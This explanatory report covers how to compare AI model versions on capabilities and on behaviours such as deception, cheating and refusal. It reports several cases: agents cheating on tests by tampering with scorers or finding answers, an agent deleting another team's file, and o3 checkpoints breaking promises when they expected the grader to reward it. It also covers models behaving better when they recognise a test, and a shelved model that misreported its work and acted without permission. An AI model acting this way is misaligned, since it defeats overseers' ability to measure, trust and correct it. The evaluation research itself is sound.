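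Test makers can write new tasks from scratch instead of drawing them from recent events. Epoch AI describes DeepSWE as 113 such tasks for real software projects. Nobody has added the solutions to those projects, so a model can't learn them from the public code.

Benchmark makers can also keep items private. According to Verdent, a maker of AI coding tools, SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks, 858 held-out tasks and 276 private ones. A gain on the public tasks but not on comparable private ones would suggest contamination. Private items can still leak, and outsiders can't check them for faults like those OpenAI found in the public set. For items that have to be public, OpenAI recommends password protection and canary strings, which are unique pieces of text that developers can search for to remove a test from their training data. Both depend on developers filtering out the test.

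## Joining different tests into one long trend

Writing new questions protects a test from contamination, but scores from different years then come from different tests. Evaluators also have to replace tests that saturate, which Epoch AI notes tends to happen within one to three years. A claim about how fast models have improved since GPT-4 therefore has to combine results from several tests.

A test separates models only within a limited range of ability. o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, a 2019 test of everyday reasoning, and the earliest GPT models would all score 0% on FrontierMath. Scores on one benchmark therefore tend to follow an S-shaped curve over time, even when models improve at a constant rate. Someone who sees only the flat top of the curve may think progress has stopped. To follow a long series of releases, a tester needs easy, medium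 and hard tests, and a way to work out how much harder each is than the last.

### One scale for models and tests

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give every model a capability and every benchmark a difficulty on the same scale. Their formula for the score of a model on a benchmark is

score = σ(*α* × (*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ)

- *C* is the model's capability.
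- *D* is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.
- *α* is the benchmark's slope. A test whose items are all about equally hard has a steep slope, because a model that can solve one can soon solve most of them.
- σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

Suppose a new version raises capability from 1.80 to 2.35. On three tests with a slope of 2, the scores would be:

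| Difficulty of the test | Older version (1.80) | Newer version (2.35) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 99% |
| 2 | 40% | 67% |
| 4 | 1% | 4% |

The same improvement adds 27 points on the middle test and about 2 on each of the others.

The formula comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. Item response models normally fit a curve to each question. Ho and colleagues used average benchmark scores instead, because many benchmarks don't publish results for each question. A drawback is that a benchmark's weight depends on how its makers divide it. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight.

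### How the fit works

Models that have taken both tests link them, much as shared questions link two editions of one test. Suppose an easy test has a difficulty of 0, a hard test has an unknown difficulty, and both have a slope of 2. An old model took only the easy test and scored 73%, which gives it a capability of 0.50. Another model scored 95% on the easy test and 26% on the hard one. Its easy-test score gives it a capability of 1.47, and its hard-test score places the hard test's difficulty 0.52 above that, at about 2. A new model that took only the hard test and scored 67% therefore has a capability of about 2.35, which is 1.85 above the old model. In practice the slope of the hard test is also unknown, so at least two models have to take both tests, and more are needed to average out the noise.

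Ho and colleagues estimate all the values together. A program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values.

The scores alone cannot determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction, because only the difference *C* − *D* matters. Doubling every slope and halving every capability and difficulty also leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore set the zero point and unit by fixing WinoGrande's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1.

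The data consisted of 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The best models' capability rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. A year's rise is about the difference between GPT-4.5 (2.09) and GPT-5 at high reasoning effort (2.65). The program did not use release dates or computing power, so the steady rise was not built into the method.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index in late 2026

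Epoch AI publishes a continuously updated version of this scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which now covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. Epoch AI adjusts the scores for lucky guesses and for known errors such as those in FrontierMath. The index has no maximum, and its scale is set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two models were 0.84 units apart in the 2025 paper, so one of the old units equals about 24 ECI points, and a rate of 0.55 units a year is about 13 ECI points a year.

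In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the highest score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. The best non-reasoning models had improved by 6 points a year. In November, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174. The previous high was 169, for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI said the new score was above the earlier trend for reasoning models.

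The September trend line reaches 168 by 12 November, with a 90% prediction interval for the next record model of 164.5 to 174.1. Fable 5.2 is therefore at the upper edge of what the old trend allowed. But the estimates for older models have changed since then. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave Astra a score of 166 when it came out, and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. Epoch AI had Fable 5.1 at 166 by October, and Astra was at 169 by November. If the same changes raised Fable 5.2's score by a similar 2 or 3 points, it would have scored about 171 or 172 on September's scale, well inside the interval.

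Old scores change because Epoch AI estimates model capabilities and benchmark difficulties together. A new result for one model changes the estimated difficulty of that benchmark, which in turn changes the estimated capability of every other model tested on it. Changes to the method can also change scores. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a switch to a statistical model that gives better-founded uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. Anyone comparing two versions should take both scores from the same day's edition of the index.

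### One number for many abilities

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number cannot fully describe a model's abilities. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, a test that uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. They argue that the simple formula still predicts scores well. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, it accounts for 71% of the variation between models on average.

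An overall score can still hide the difference a user cares about. At its release, GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 2 points overall, but it trailed 164 to 167 in a version of the index based on software engineering benchmarks. The overall ranking would have misled a programmer choosing between the two.

A high score also doesn't mean that a model can do a particular job. Epoch AI tested six models, including the index's leaders, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees.

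### Missing scores and best scores

The 2025 study by Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 it would have had if every model had taken every benchmark. They left out models with three or fewer scores and found that changing this rule made little difference to their results. They warn that they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, since few models had yet done well on them.

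Individual estimates can be very uncertain. In the September data, Qwen3-Max scores 143.8, with a 90% interval of 140.5 to 157.8, which is wider than a year of progress. The index also has separate scores for the two GPT-4 snapshots that people argued about in 2023. The March snapshot scores 126.2 (interval 120.8 to 130.1) and the June snapshot 121.9 (116.0 to 124.2), but the intervals overlap too much to settle the argument.

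Epoch AI takes each model's best score on a benchmark across reasoning efforts and providers to capture the upper end of what the model can do. But the best of several noisy results is usually too high. If six settings are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best score will average about 2.5 points above the true value. A score from a model tested at only one setting has no such upward bias. Newer models often have more effort levels, so this could slightly exaggerate progress. Many of the scores also come from outside sources that used different scaffolds for different models.

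### Do equal steps mean equal progress?

A rise from 130 to 140 on the index and a rise from 160 to 170 are equal only in the sense that, on any one test, both multiply the odds of success (the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones) by the same factor. In the example with a slope of 2, the step of 0.55 triples the odds, from 0.67 to 2 on the test of difficulty 2 and from 37 to 110 on the test of difficulty 0. The two rises are not necessarily equally useful, or equally hard for a developer to achieve.

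The straight trend line also depends on the choice of scale. If *H* = *e*ᶜ and *T* = *e*ᴰ, where *C* is capability and *D* is difficulty, the formula becomes σ(*α* × (ln *H* − ln *T*)). This version predicts the same scores and ranks the models in the same order, but a steady rise in *C* becomes exponential growth in *H*. Scores alone can't show which description is right, so claims that progress is "linear" or "exponential" mean little unless the unit has a meaning of its own.

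Ho and colleagues suggest two ways to interpret capability scores. One is to compare them with the gap between two familiar models, for example by saying that o1-mini was half as far above GPT-4 as GPT-5 was. The other is to convert the scores into the length of task that a model can complete. Scores and task lengths were closely related (*R*² = 0.85), and a gain of 0.55 units a year corresponded to tasks getting about 7.6 times as long each year.

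Some research treats differences in ECI points as distances. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) found that the median academic paper on language models tested models 10.45 ECI points below the best available at the time, which it describes as 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The ranking alone is enough to show that researchers test outdated or weaker models, but the "1.3 times" comparison is valid only if a point represents the same amount of improvement everywhere on the scale. Converting the gap into time depends on the assumed rate of progress. The gap equals about 9 months at 14 points a year, but 21 months at 6 points a year.

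### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon has a more natural unit, human working time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task that an agent is expected to complete in half of its attempts. Length is measured by the time a human expert takes, and the agent is usually several times faster. The tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

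METR has each model attempt each task several times and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = σ(*β* × (ln *h* − ln *t*))

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon and *β* is the slope. This is the same kind of formula as Epoch AI's, except that task difficulty comes from human working time instead of the models' scores, and each model, rather than each test, has its own slope.

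The slope *β* determines how quickly a model becomes unreliable as tasks get longer. A model with a 50% horizon of 8 hours has an 80% horizon of 2 hours if *β* is 1, but only 30 minutes if *β* is 0.5. A new version can therefore improve on one horizon and get worse on the other.

A model with a horizon of 2 hours may succeed every time on some 2-hour tasks and fail every time on others, rather than completing each one in half of its attempts. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 1.5 to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The measure is also hard to extend to very long projects. METR (2026) points out that all its tasks are self-contained, while most work that takes people months requires collaboration.

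### The same models on a revised set of tasks

In January 2026, METR expanded its test from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, and more than doubled the number that take people at least 8 hours, from 14 to 31. It also moved to different testing software. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives old and new estimates for the same models, including these:

| Model | Old horizon | New horizon | Change |
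|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

Testing the same models on the new tasks instead of the old ones raised the ratio of GPT-5's horizon to the first GPT-4's from about 26 to 61. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days, which raised the growth rate from 4.6 to 6.9 times a year.

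METR attributes most of the differences to the tasks and to random variation between runs. It checked the new software separately by running five models on the old tasks with both the old and new software. o3's horizon fell from 94 to 78 minutes, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes. On the new tasks, three models had nearly the same horizons with either software. METR concluded that the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them.

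Most of the new estimates were within the old confidence intervals, but this is only limited reassurance because the intervals show how much a result might change with a completely new set of tasks, and the two sets shared most of their tasks. The human times are also uncertain, since only 5 of the 31 longest tasks have measured times and METR estimated the rest.

In March 2026, METR corrected its results again by removing a penalty in its software that had made the fitted curves slightly too shallow. The change lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected those of earlier models less, according to METR (2026).

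The same analysis shows how much Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of about 12 hours depends on reasonable choices:

- Using only the private tasks reduces it by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference comes from a handful of public machine-learning tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.
- Other plausible curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.
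- Correcting for errors in the human times might reduce it by 25% to 40%, though METR considers this very uncertain.

In another check, METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into successes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better. Failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. A new version that stopped making careless mistakes on short tasks could therefore have a shorter 50% horizon. Its 80% horizon would rise, as Opus 4.6's did, so readers should look at both.

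The test is also running out of hard tasks. None takes people more than 30 hours, and since May 2026 METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In that range, a few long tasks have a large influence on the result. *How to game the METR plot* argues that a model could gain a lot by getting some of them right through luck or overfitting.

### When to trust a change of trend

Ho and colleagues tested whether their method could detect a sudden acceleration. They generated artificial scores for models whose rate of improvement doubled at a known date, and fitted two straight lines that met at a break. They counted an acceleration as detected if the second line was at least twice as steep as the first. With moderate noise, the method detected the doubling within two to three months. But when they generated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time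 on average.

Suppose progress really accelerates in one out of five periods and the method detects every acceleration. It would also raise false alarms in 38% of the other periods, so only about 40% of all alarms would be real. On the actual data, the method put a break in April 2024, when the rate rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. The new rate was 1.95 times the old one, just below the threshold for an alarm.

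In a stricter test, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of trend, including a single straight line, to the earlier data and compared how well each predicted later models. This matters because a flexible curve can always follow past data closely. Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways, one of which prevents more frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

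The ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests all showed progress accelerating. Separate trend lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, based on a machine-learning test called WeirdML, did not show an acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

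The three positive results are not fully independent, because the mathematics index uses several benchmarks that are also part of the ECI, and the current ECI includes METR's time horizons. The results also mostly cover programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and developers have concentrated their training. The evidence for an acceleration in those fields is good, but it doesn't extend to work that is harder to grade.

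The size of the acceleration is less certain than its existence, partly because the index may not space points evenly. The best non-reasoning models in Epoch AI's September data range from 126 to 138 points, and the best reasoning models from 137 to 162. If the index stretched differences above 137, constant progress would also look like an acceleration from 6 to 14 points a year. But o1-mini reached 136.6 in September 2024, and no non-reasoning model beat that score until GPT-4.5, more than five months later. Reasoning models were therefore ahead during that period, however the points are spaced.

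A change in trend is credible when it appears in one edition of the scale with all models re-estimated together, predicts later releases better than a straight line does, remains under different choices of tasks and models, and also appears in measures based on different data. Fable 5.2's score of 174 does not meet these conditions yet, because one release cannot establish a new slope. If the pace had doubled from 14 to 28 points a year, the best score would take about five months to rise from the middle of the September prediction interval to above its upper edge.

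## Comparing honesty, refusal and other tendencies across versions

Developers and users also want to know whether a new version deceives, cheats or refuses more often than the old one. Testing this means comparing the share of conversations in which each version does these things. Such tendencies are harder to compare than skills because the share is often below 1%, another AI model usually classifies the replies, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than with real users.

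A version that refused everything would score 100% on a test of whether it refuses harmful requests, so showing that refusals have improved also requires results on harmless requests.

### How many trials a rare behaviour needs

Suppose an older version deceives the user in 0.4% of trials and a newer one in 0.9%. To detect a difference between two rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ with 80% power at the 5% level, a tester needs about

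*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

independent trials of each version. The factor 7.84 is 2.8 squared, where 2.8 is the number of standard errors in a minimum detectable difference. Here *n* is about 4,000, the figure that Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, also gives. The tester would expect 16 incidents from the older version and 36 from the newer one. With only 500 trials each, the expected numbers are 2 and 4.5, and in about one comparison in five the worse version would show no more incidents than the better one.

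The rarer the behaviour, the more trials it takes to notice that its rate has doubled:

| Change in the true rate | Trials needed per version |
|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | about 200 |
| 1% to 2% | about 2,300 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | about 23,500 |

A model can have an incident rate above zero even if a test records no incidents. After *n* trials with no incidents, the 95% upper limit on the rate is roughly 3/*n*, so 500 such trials are still compatible with a rate of 0.6%.

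These numbers apply to independent trials. In Kaplan's data, asking the same question in several wordings multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three, so a comparison that needs 4,000 independent trials could need as many as 12,000. A well-known misalignment test that Kaplan mentions has only eight independent questions.

Chance matters for more common behaviours too. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counted how often models tried to cheat in its cybersecurity tests, for example by searching the internet for the answer. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs, GPT-5.5 in 54 and GPT-5.6 Sol in 60, according to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report whose headline named GPT-5.4 as the worst. The largest gap between these versions is 2.7 percentage points, with an unpaired 95% interval from about −1.5 to +7. Detecting a true gap of that size would take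 about 2,300 runs of each version, so the counts don't show that OpenAI's models tried to cheat less after GPT-5.4.

A tester can detect a change in a tendency with fewer trials by choosing questions on which the model misbehaves fairly often. The measured rate then no longer estimates how often users will encounter the behaviour.

### An instrument tested on known changes

Kaplan built a test of this kind and measured its precision. The test uses stems, which are questions designed to reveal one tendency, such as whether the model would accept being stopped by its operator. Each stem has six paraphrases. Thirty stems test for self-interest by checking whether the model declines resources, access or influence that its task doesn't require. Another 30 test acceptance of oversight, and 35 single questions from HarmBench, a public benchmark, test refusal of harmful requests. An AI classifier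 sorts the replies. On self-interest, a reply counts as aligned only if it declines the extra resource, so a hedged reply doesn't count.

To produce changes of known strength, Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 medical questions with answers. One training set had only correct answers, while in the others between 1% and 100% of the answers were subtly harmful, a share Kaplan calls the dose. Kaplan mainly compares each model with the version trained only on correct answers, because fine-tuning can change behaviour whatever its content. Training on correct answers alone lowered Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests by 19 percentage points.

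For the null test, every model answered every question twice. On self-interest, the two samples typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% interval excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, the number expected by chance. Kaplan also had the classifier score 600 replies a second time, and it gave the same label 98.5% of the time. In the self-interest comparisons, the models' randomness accounted for 73% to 96% of the variability and the classifier for 2% to 16%. Adding questions would therefore improve precision more than using a better classifier.

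The test could reliably detect shifts in self-interest as small as about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on. In that mode, Qwen gave the aligned answer about 95% of the time, so its replies varied little. For Qwen with reasoning off and for Llama, the smallest detectable shift was 6.5 to 11 points, and detecting a 5-point shift would take 50 to 140 stems instead of 30. With the 35 harmful requests, the smallest detectable shift was 11 to 23 points.

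### A change that reasoning concealed

The table shows how far each fine-tuned model's aligned rate on self-interest fell or rose, in points, compared with the same model trained on correct advice:

| Share of harmful answers in training | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama (has no reasoning mode) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not trained |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not trained |
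| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, the 90% interval for the 75% model's change lies within 3 percentage points of zero, so a tester using an equivalence bound of 5 points would have declared the model unchanged. With reasoning off, the same model gave the aligned answer 30 points less often. On medical questions that Kaplan had kept out of the training data, it gave harmful answers to 2% with reasoning on and 42% with reasoning off.

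In a separate experiment, just 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of the change, reducing the 75% model's shift from 21 points to 5. As far as Kaplan could tell from the written reasoning, the model wasn't planning something harmful and then covering it up, since less than 2% of replies had misaligned reasoning followed by an aligned answer. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have mainly changed how the model answers directly, or reasoning may let the model's original safety training take effect. Part of the effect may be a ceiling, because reasoning pushes every model towards 100%, but a ceiling can't account for 30 points.

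Two versions can therefore look equally safe at the default reasoning effort but differ widely when a customer turns reasoning off to save money, so Kaplan recommends testing with reasoning both on and off.

An overall average can also hide a change in one tendency. In Kaplan's preliminary run, which covered seven tendencies, the overall aligned rate of the 100% model fell by 2.6 points, well within the noise, but its aligned rate on self-interest fell by about 18 points. Kaplan then wrote new stems for the tendencies that had moved most and measured a 12-point drop on self-interest. The new stems were necessary because a result picked for being large normally shrinks somewhat when it is measured again.

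The study is strong evidence that a change of this kind can stay hidden, but it can't show how often real updates cause one. Kaplan tested two models with 8 to 9 billion weights, in chat conversations only, and didn't test any closed model or provider update. Kaplan did only one training run for most doses. The reasoning-on scores came from different servers, and scores for an unchanged model varied by up to about 3 points between them. Kaplan also discarded replies that ran out of tokens and asked again, which may have hidden some of the shift.

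### Errors by the AI judge

An AI judge makes two kinds of error. Let *r* be the true rate of a bad behaviour, *s* the share of bad replies that the judge flags, and *f* the share of good replies that it flags by mistake. Then

measured rate = *f* + (*s* − *f*) × *r*

If *s* and *f* are the same for both versions, the measured difference between the versions is (*s* − *f*) times the real one. Kaplan's judge of medical answers flagged 77% of answers known to be harmful (*s*) and none of the correct ones (*f*). With those error rates, a real rise of 40 points would appear as a rise of about 31, so the tester would get the direction right but underestimate the size.

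Even if a judge's false alarms raise both versions' measured rates about equally, they make the difference harder to detect, especially when the behaviour is rare. If a judge catches every bad reply but wrongly flags 1% of good ones, true rates of 0.4% and 0.9% are measured as about 1.4% and 1.9%. The gap is still about half a percentage point, but detecting it takes about 10,300 trials per version instead of 4,000.

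Changing the judge can produce the same gap even when the two versions behave the same. Suppose both versions have a true rate of 0.4%, and the tester scores the older one with a judge that wrongly flags 1% of good replies and the newer one with a judge that wrongly flags 1.5%. The measured rates are again about 1.4% and 1.9%.

Published rates of cheating on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, differ by far more than that. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) cites one audit that found cheating in 3.4% of successful runs, while its own audit found it in 37.1%. The audits covered different models, so the judges may not account for the whole gap. But someone who took an old version's rate from the first audit and a new version's from the second couldn't tell whether the difference came from the model or the audit.

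Using the same judge for both versions does not always make the comparison fair, because the judge's errors may depend on how a reply is written. Suppose two versions each deceive the user in 10% of replies. The judge catches 90% of the older version's deceptions, which are blunt, but only 60% of the newer version's, which come in long, courteous answers. The measured rates are then 9% and 6%, so the newer version appears a third less deceptive.

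Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel if they are the same before and after a change, and offers the null test as direct evidence. But that test compares a model with itself, so the writing style is the same in both samples and the test can't detect a bias that depends on style. A related weakness is that Kaplan's own classifier labeled even replies in which the model had misunderstood the question. When Kaplan set those replies aside, the main results held, but three marginal ones no longer excluded zero, including a 6-point effect of risky financial advice on Qwen.

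The remedy is to store all replies, score both versions with one judge, and have people check samples from each version without knowing which version wrote them. They should check unflagged replies too, since checking only the flagged ones can't reveal what the judge missed. In the imaginary case, with 1,000 replies per version, the check might look like this:

| | Older version | Newer version |
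|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the judge and confirmed by people | 90 | 60 |
| Not flagged | 910 | 940 |
| Deceptive replies that people find in a random 200 of the unflagged | 2 | 9 |
| Estimated deceptive replies among all the unflagged | 9 | 42 |
| Estimated total | 99 (9.9%) | 102 (10.2%) |

After the correction, the apparent improvement disappears. The correction is itself uncertain because it multiplies small counts by almost five, and for behaviours that occur in well under 1% of replies, people would have to read thousands of unflagged replies.

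Human checks are often small. In Kaplan's study, an AI assistant labelled 60 replies to check the classifier, and Kaplan labelled 20 of them. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI estimated how many cases of cheating its AI monitor misses by checking it against cases that people had identified. AISI treats the resulting rates as lower bounds. For some behaviours, testers can largely avoid the problem. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) plants shortcuts in coding tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one.

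### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. It offers a rival explanation whenever a new version seems more honest or more careful than the old one. If a model recognises a share *a* of the items as tests,

measured rate = (1 − *a*) × rate when unaware + *a* × rate when aware

Suppose both versions misbehave in 10% of cases when they believe the situation is real and in 2% when they recognise a test. The older version recognises 20% of the test items as such, and the newer one 60%. Their measured rates are then 8.4% and 5.2%, so the newer version appears to have improved by more than a third, but users would see no difference.

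Kaplan reviews research from 2025 and 2026 showing that models can often tell when they are being tested, and that larger open models are better at it. Newer versions may therefore have a growing advantage, but it is much less clear how much this changes their behaviour. One of the 2026 studies found that writing that they are being tested has little effect on what reasoning models do. However, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

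Kaplan's measurements fit the view that the effect is small, at least for changes that nobody intended. Two AI judges rated the questions 6 out of 7 for how much they looked like a test, but the stems that looked most like tests shifted no less than the others. Explicit mentions of being tested appeared in Qwen's reasoning on 11% to 15% of questions for the unmodified model and the medical fine-tunes, and on 34% after training on risky financial advice. So a model's awareness of being tested, or at least how often it writes about it, can change between versions. The highest figure, 75%, came from the unmodified model when its prompt contained 100 harmful exchanges, and its self-interest score did not change. These measurements don't cover a model that deliberately hides a change.

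Anyone who tests two versions can make the same comparison between items. If the newer version improves by 5 points on both artificial-looking items and items taken from real use, awareness is an unlikely explanation. If it improves only on the artificial-looking ones, awareness is a plausible explanation, but so is safety training on similar prompts. Kaplan describes earlier work in which further safety training on chat-style prompts made a misaligned model look aligned in chat tests, but it still misbehaved as an agent. A test should therefore include formats that differ from the ones developers are likely to train on.

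Counting mentions of testing in the model's reasoning is easy, but it can miss cases where the model recognises a test without mentioning it. Researchers with access to the weights can also adjust a model's internal activations so that it behaves during a test as it does with real users. One team did this in 2025 with a model it had trained to behave differently when tested.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model follows its users or whatever it believes the grader rewards. When the prompt stated the grader's preference, some models took it for a trap. GPT-5.5, for example, treated the conflict between the user's and the grader's preferences as a test and wrote the code the way the user preferred. The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs by fine-tuning, so that nothing in the prompt would reveal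 the test.

### Checkpoints of one training run

Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied this method to checkpoints of o3, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of training. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. One set of documents describes a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other set reverses the two. Each copy then faced coding tasks that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The table gives the share of about 300 runs in which it broke the promise:

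| | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap grew by 62 points, with a 95% interval of about 9 points either way if the runs are independent, so sampling error can't explain it. Both checkpoints come from the same training run and were given the same test, so further reinforcement learning is the natural explanation. The researchers also checked whether the model had become more likely to adopt anyone's preferences in general. Over 14 coding evaluations, the grader's preferences tended to influence the model more as training went on, while the influence of other authorities' preferences changed comparatively little.

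The right-hand rate fell from 24% to 9%. The late checkpoint could therefore look more honest than the early one on a test where the model assumes the grader wants honesty, even though its honesty had come to depend much more on what it thought would be rewarded.

This is good evidence about a change within one training run, although the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. It doesn't show whether o3 was less honest than o1 or than later models, and it is poor evidence about the o3 that customers used because the checkpoints had no safety training.

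### Cheating rates for released models

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the security company Gray Swan, compares finished models. Its cheating rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file another team was still using. Gray Swan keeps the test items private.

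The tracker covers 20 models on this test, including a few pairs of successive versions. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports cheating rates of 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 and 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 (interval 1.2% to 7.8%). If the uncertainty for Opus 5 is larger, as one would expect at a higher rate, the interval for the 10-point drop is very roughly 3 to 17 points, so Opus 5.5 probably cheats less on scenarios like these.

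Small gaps in the ranking are weak evidence of a real difference. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, and confirming a true difference of that size would take more than 16,000 independent runs of each model. Large gaps can also mislead. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs and the Gemini 4 models in 8.0% to 19.5%, but Flash is Google's faster and cheaper line, so the difference may reflect the type of model as well as the generation.

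A cheating rate also depends on the instructions. When Kouremetis tested 22 models on Cybench tasks, explicit warnings against cheating cut the average rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, yet four models cheated more after a warning. A new version could therefore cheat less than the old one under one prompt and more under another. A low cheating rate doesn't mean a model is safe in other ways. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the most resistant to instructions hidden in web pages and files.

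Gray Swan's comparison is useful because one organisation gave the same scenarios to released models, so the results apply directly to models customers can use. It can't show why behaviour changed, since Anthropic may have altered many things between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. The newer model may also be better at recognising that a scenario is artificial.

### The model OpenAI did not release

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal the model had regressed from its predecessor in two areas. It was not always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and at times used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.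 *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

The decision is credible evidence that OpenAI's tests showed a decline. The company gave up a model that was better at long tasks and writing, and it had little to gain from inventing a fault. Evaluation awareness is also less likely to explain a decline than an improvement, because it usually makes a model look better.

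To measure the decline and check whether it exceeded chance or came from the judge, an outsider would need both versions' rates, the number of trials and OpenAI's scoring method. A developer can reasonably hold back a model because it can't rule out a serious regression, even if it hasn't proved one. The model's greater ability may also have contributed to the decline. An agent that carries tasks further without help takes more actions, so it has more chances to exceed its instructions or misreport what it did. The rate of these failures per task could therefore rise even if the rate per action stayed the same.

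OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, has the lowest cheating rate on Gray Swan's tracker, but that doesn't establish that OpenAI repaired the two faults. Gray Swan's scenarios count crossing boundaries as cheating, but misleading users about completed work is a different property. Customers also can't run the unreleased model on the same scenarios to see how it would have scored.

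## Developer-run and independent evaluation

Nobody outside OpenAI can run GPT-6.1 Astra, so the claim that it was worse than its predecessor is based on OpenAI's own tests. Unlike customers, developers can run unreleased checkpoints and retired versions, read complete logs, and learn which settings suit each model. But they choose which results to publish, and they profit when a new version looks better.

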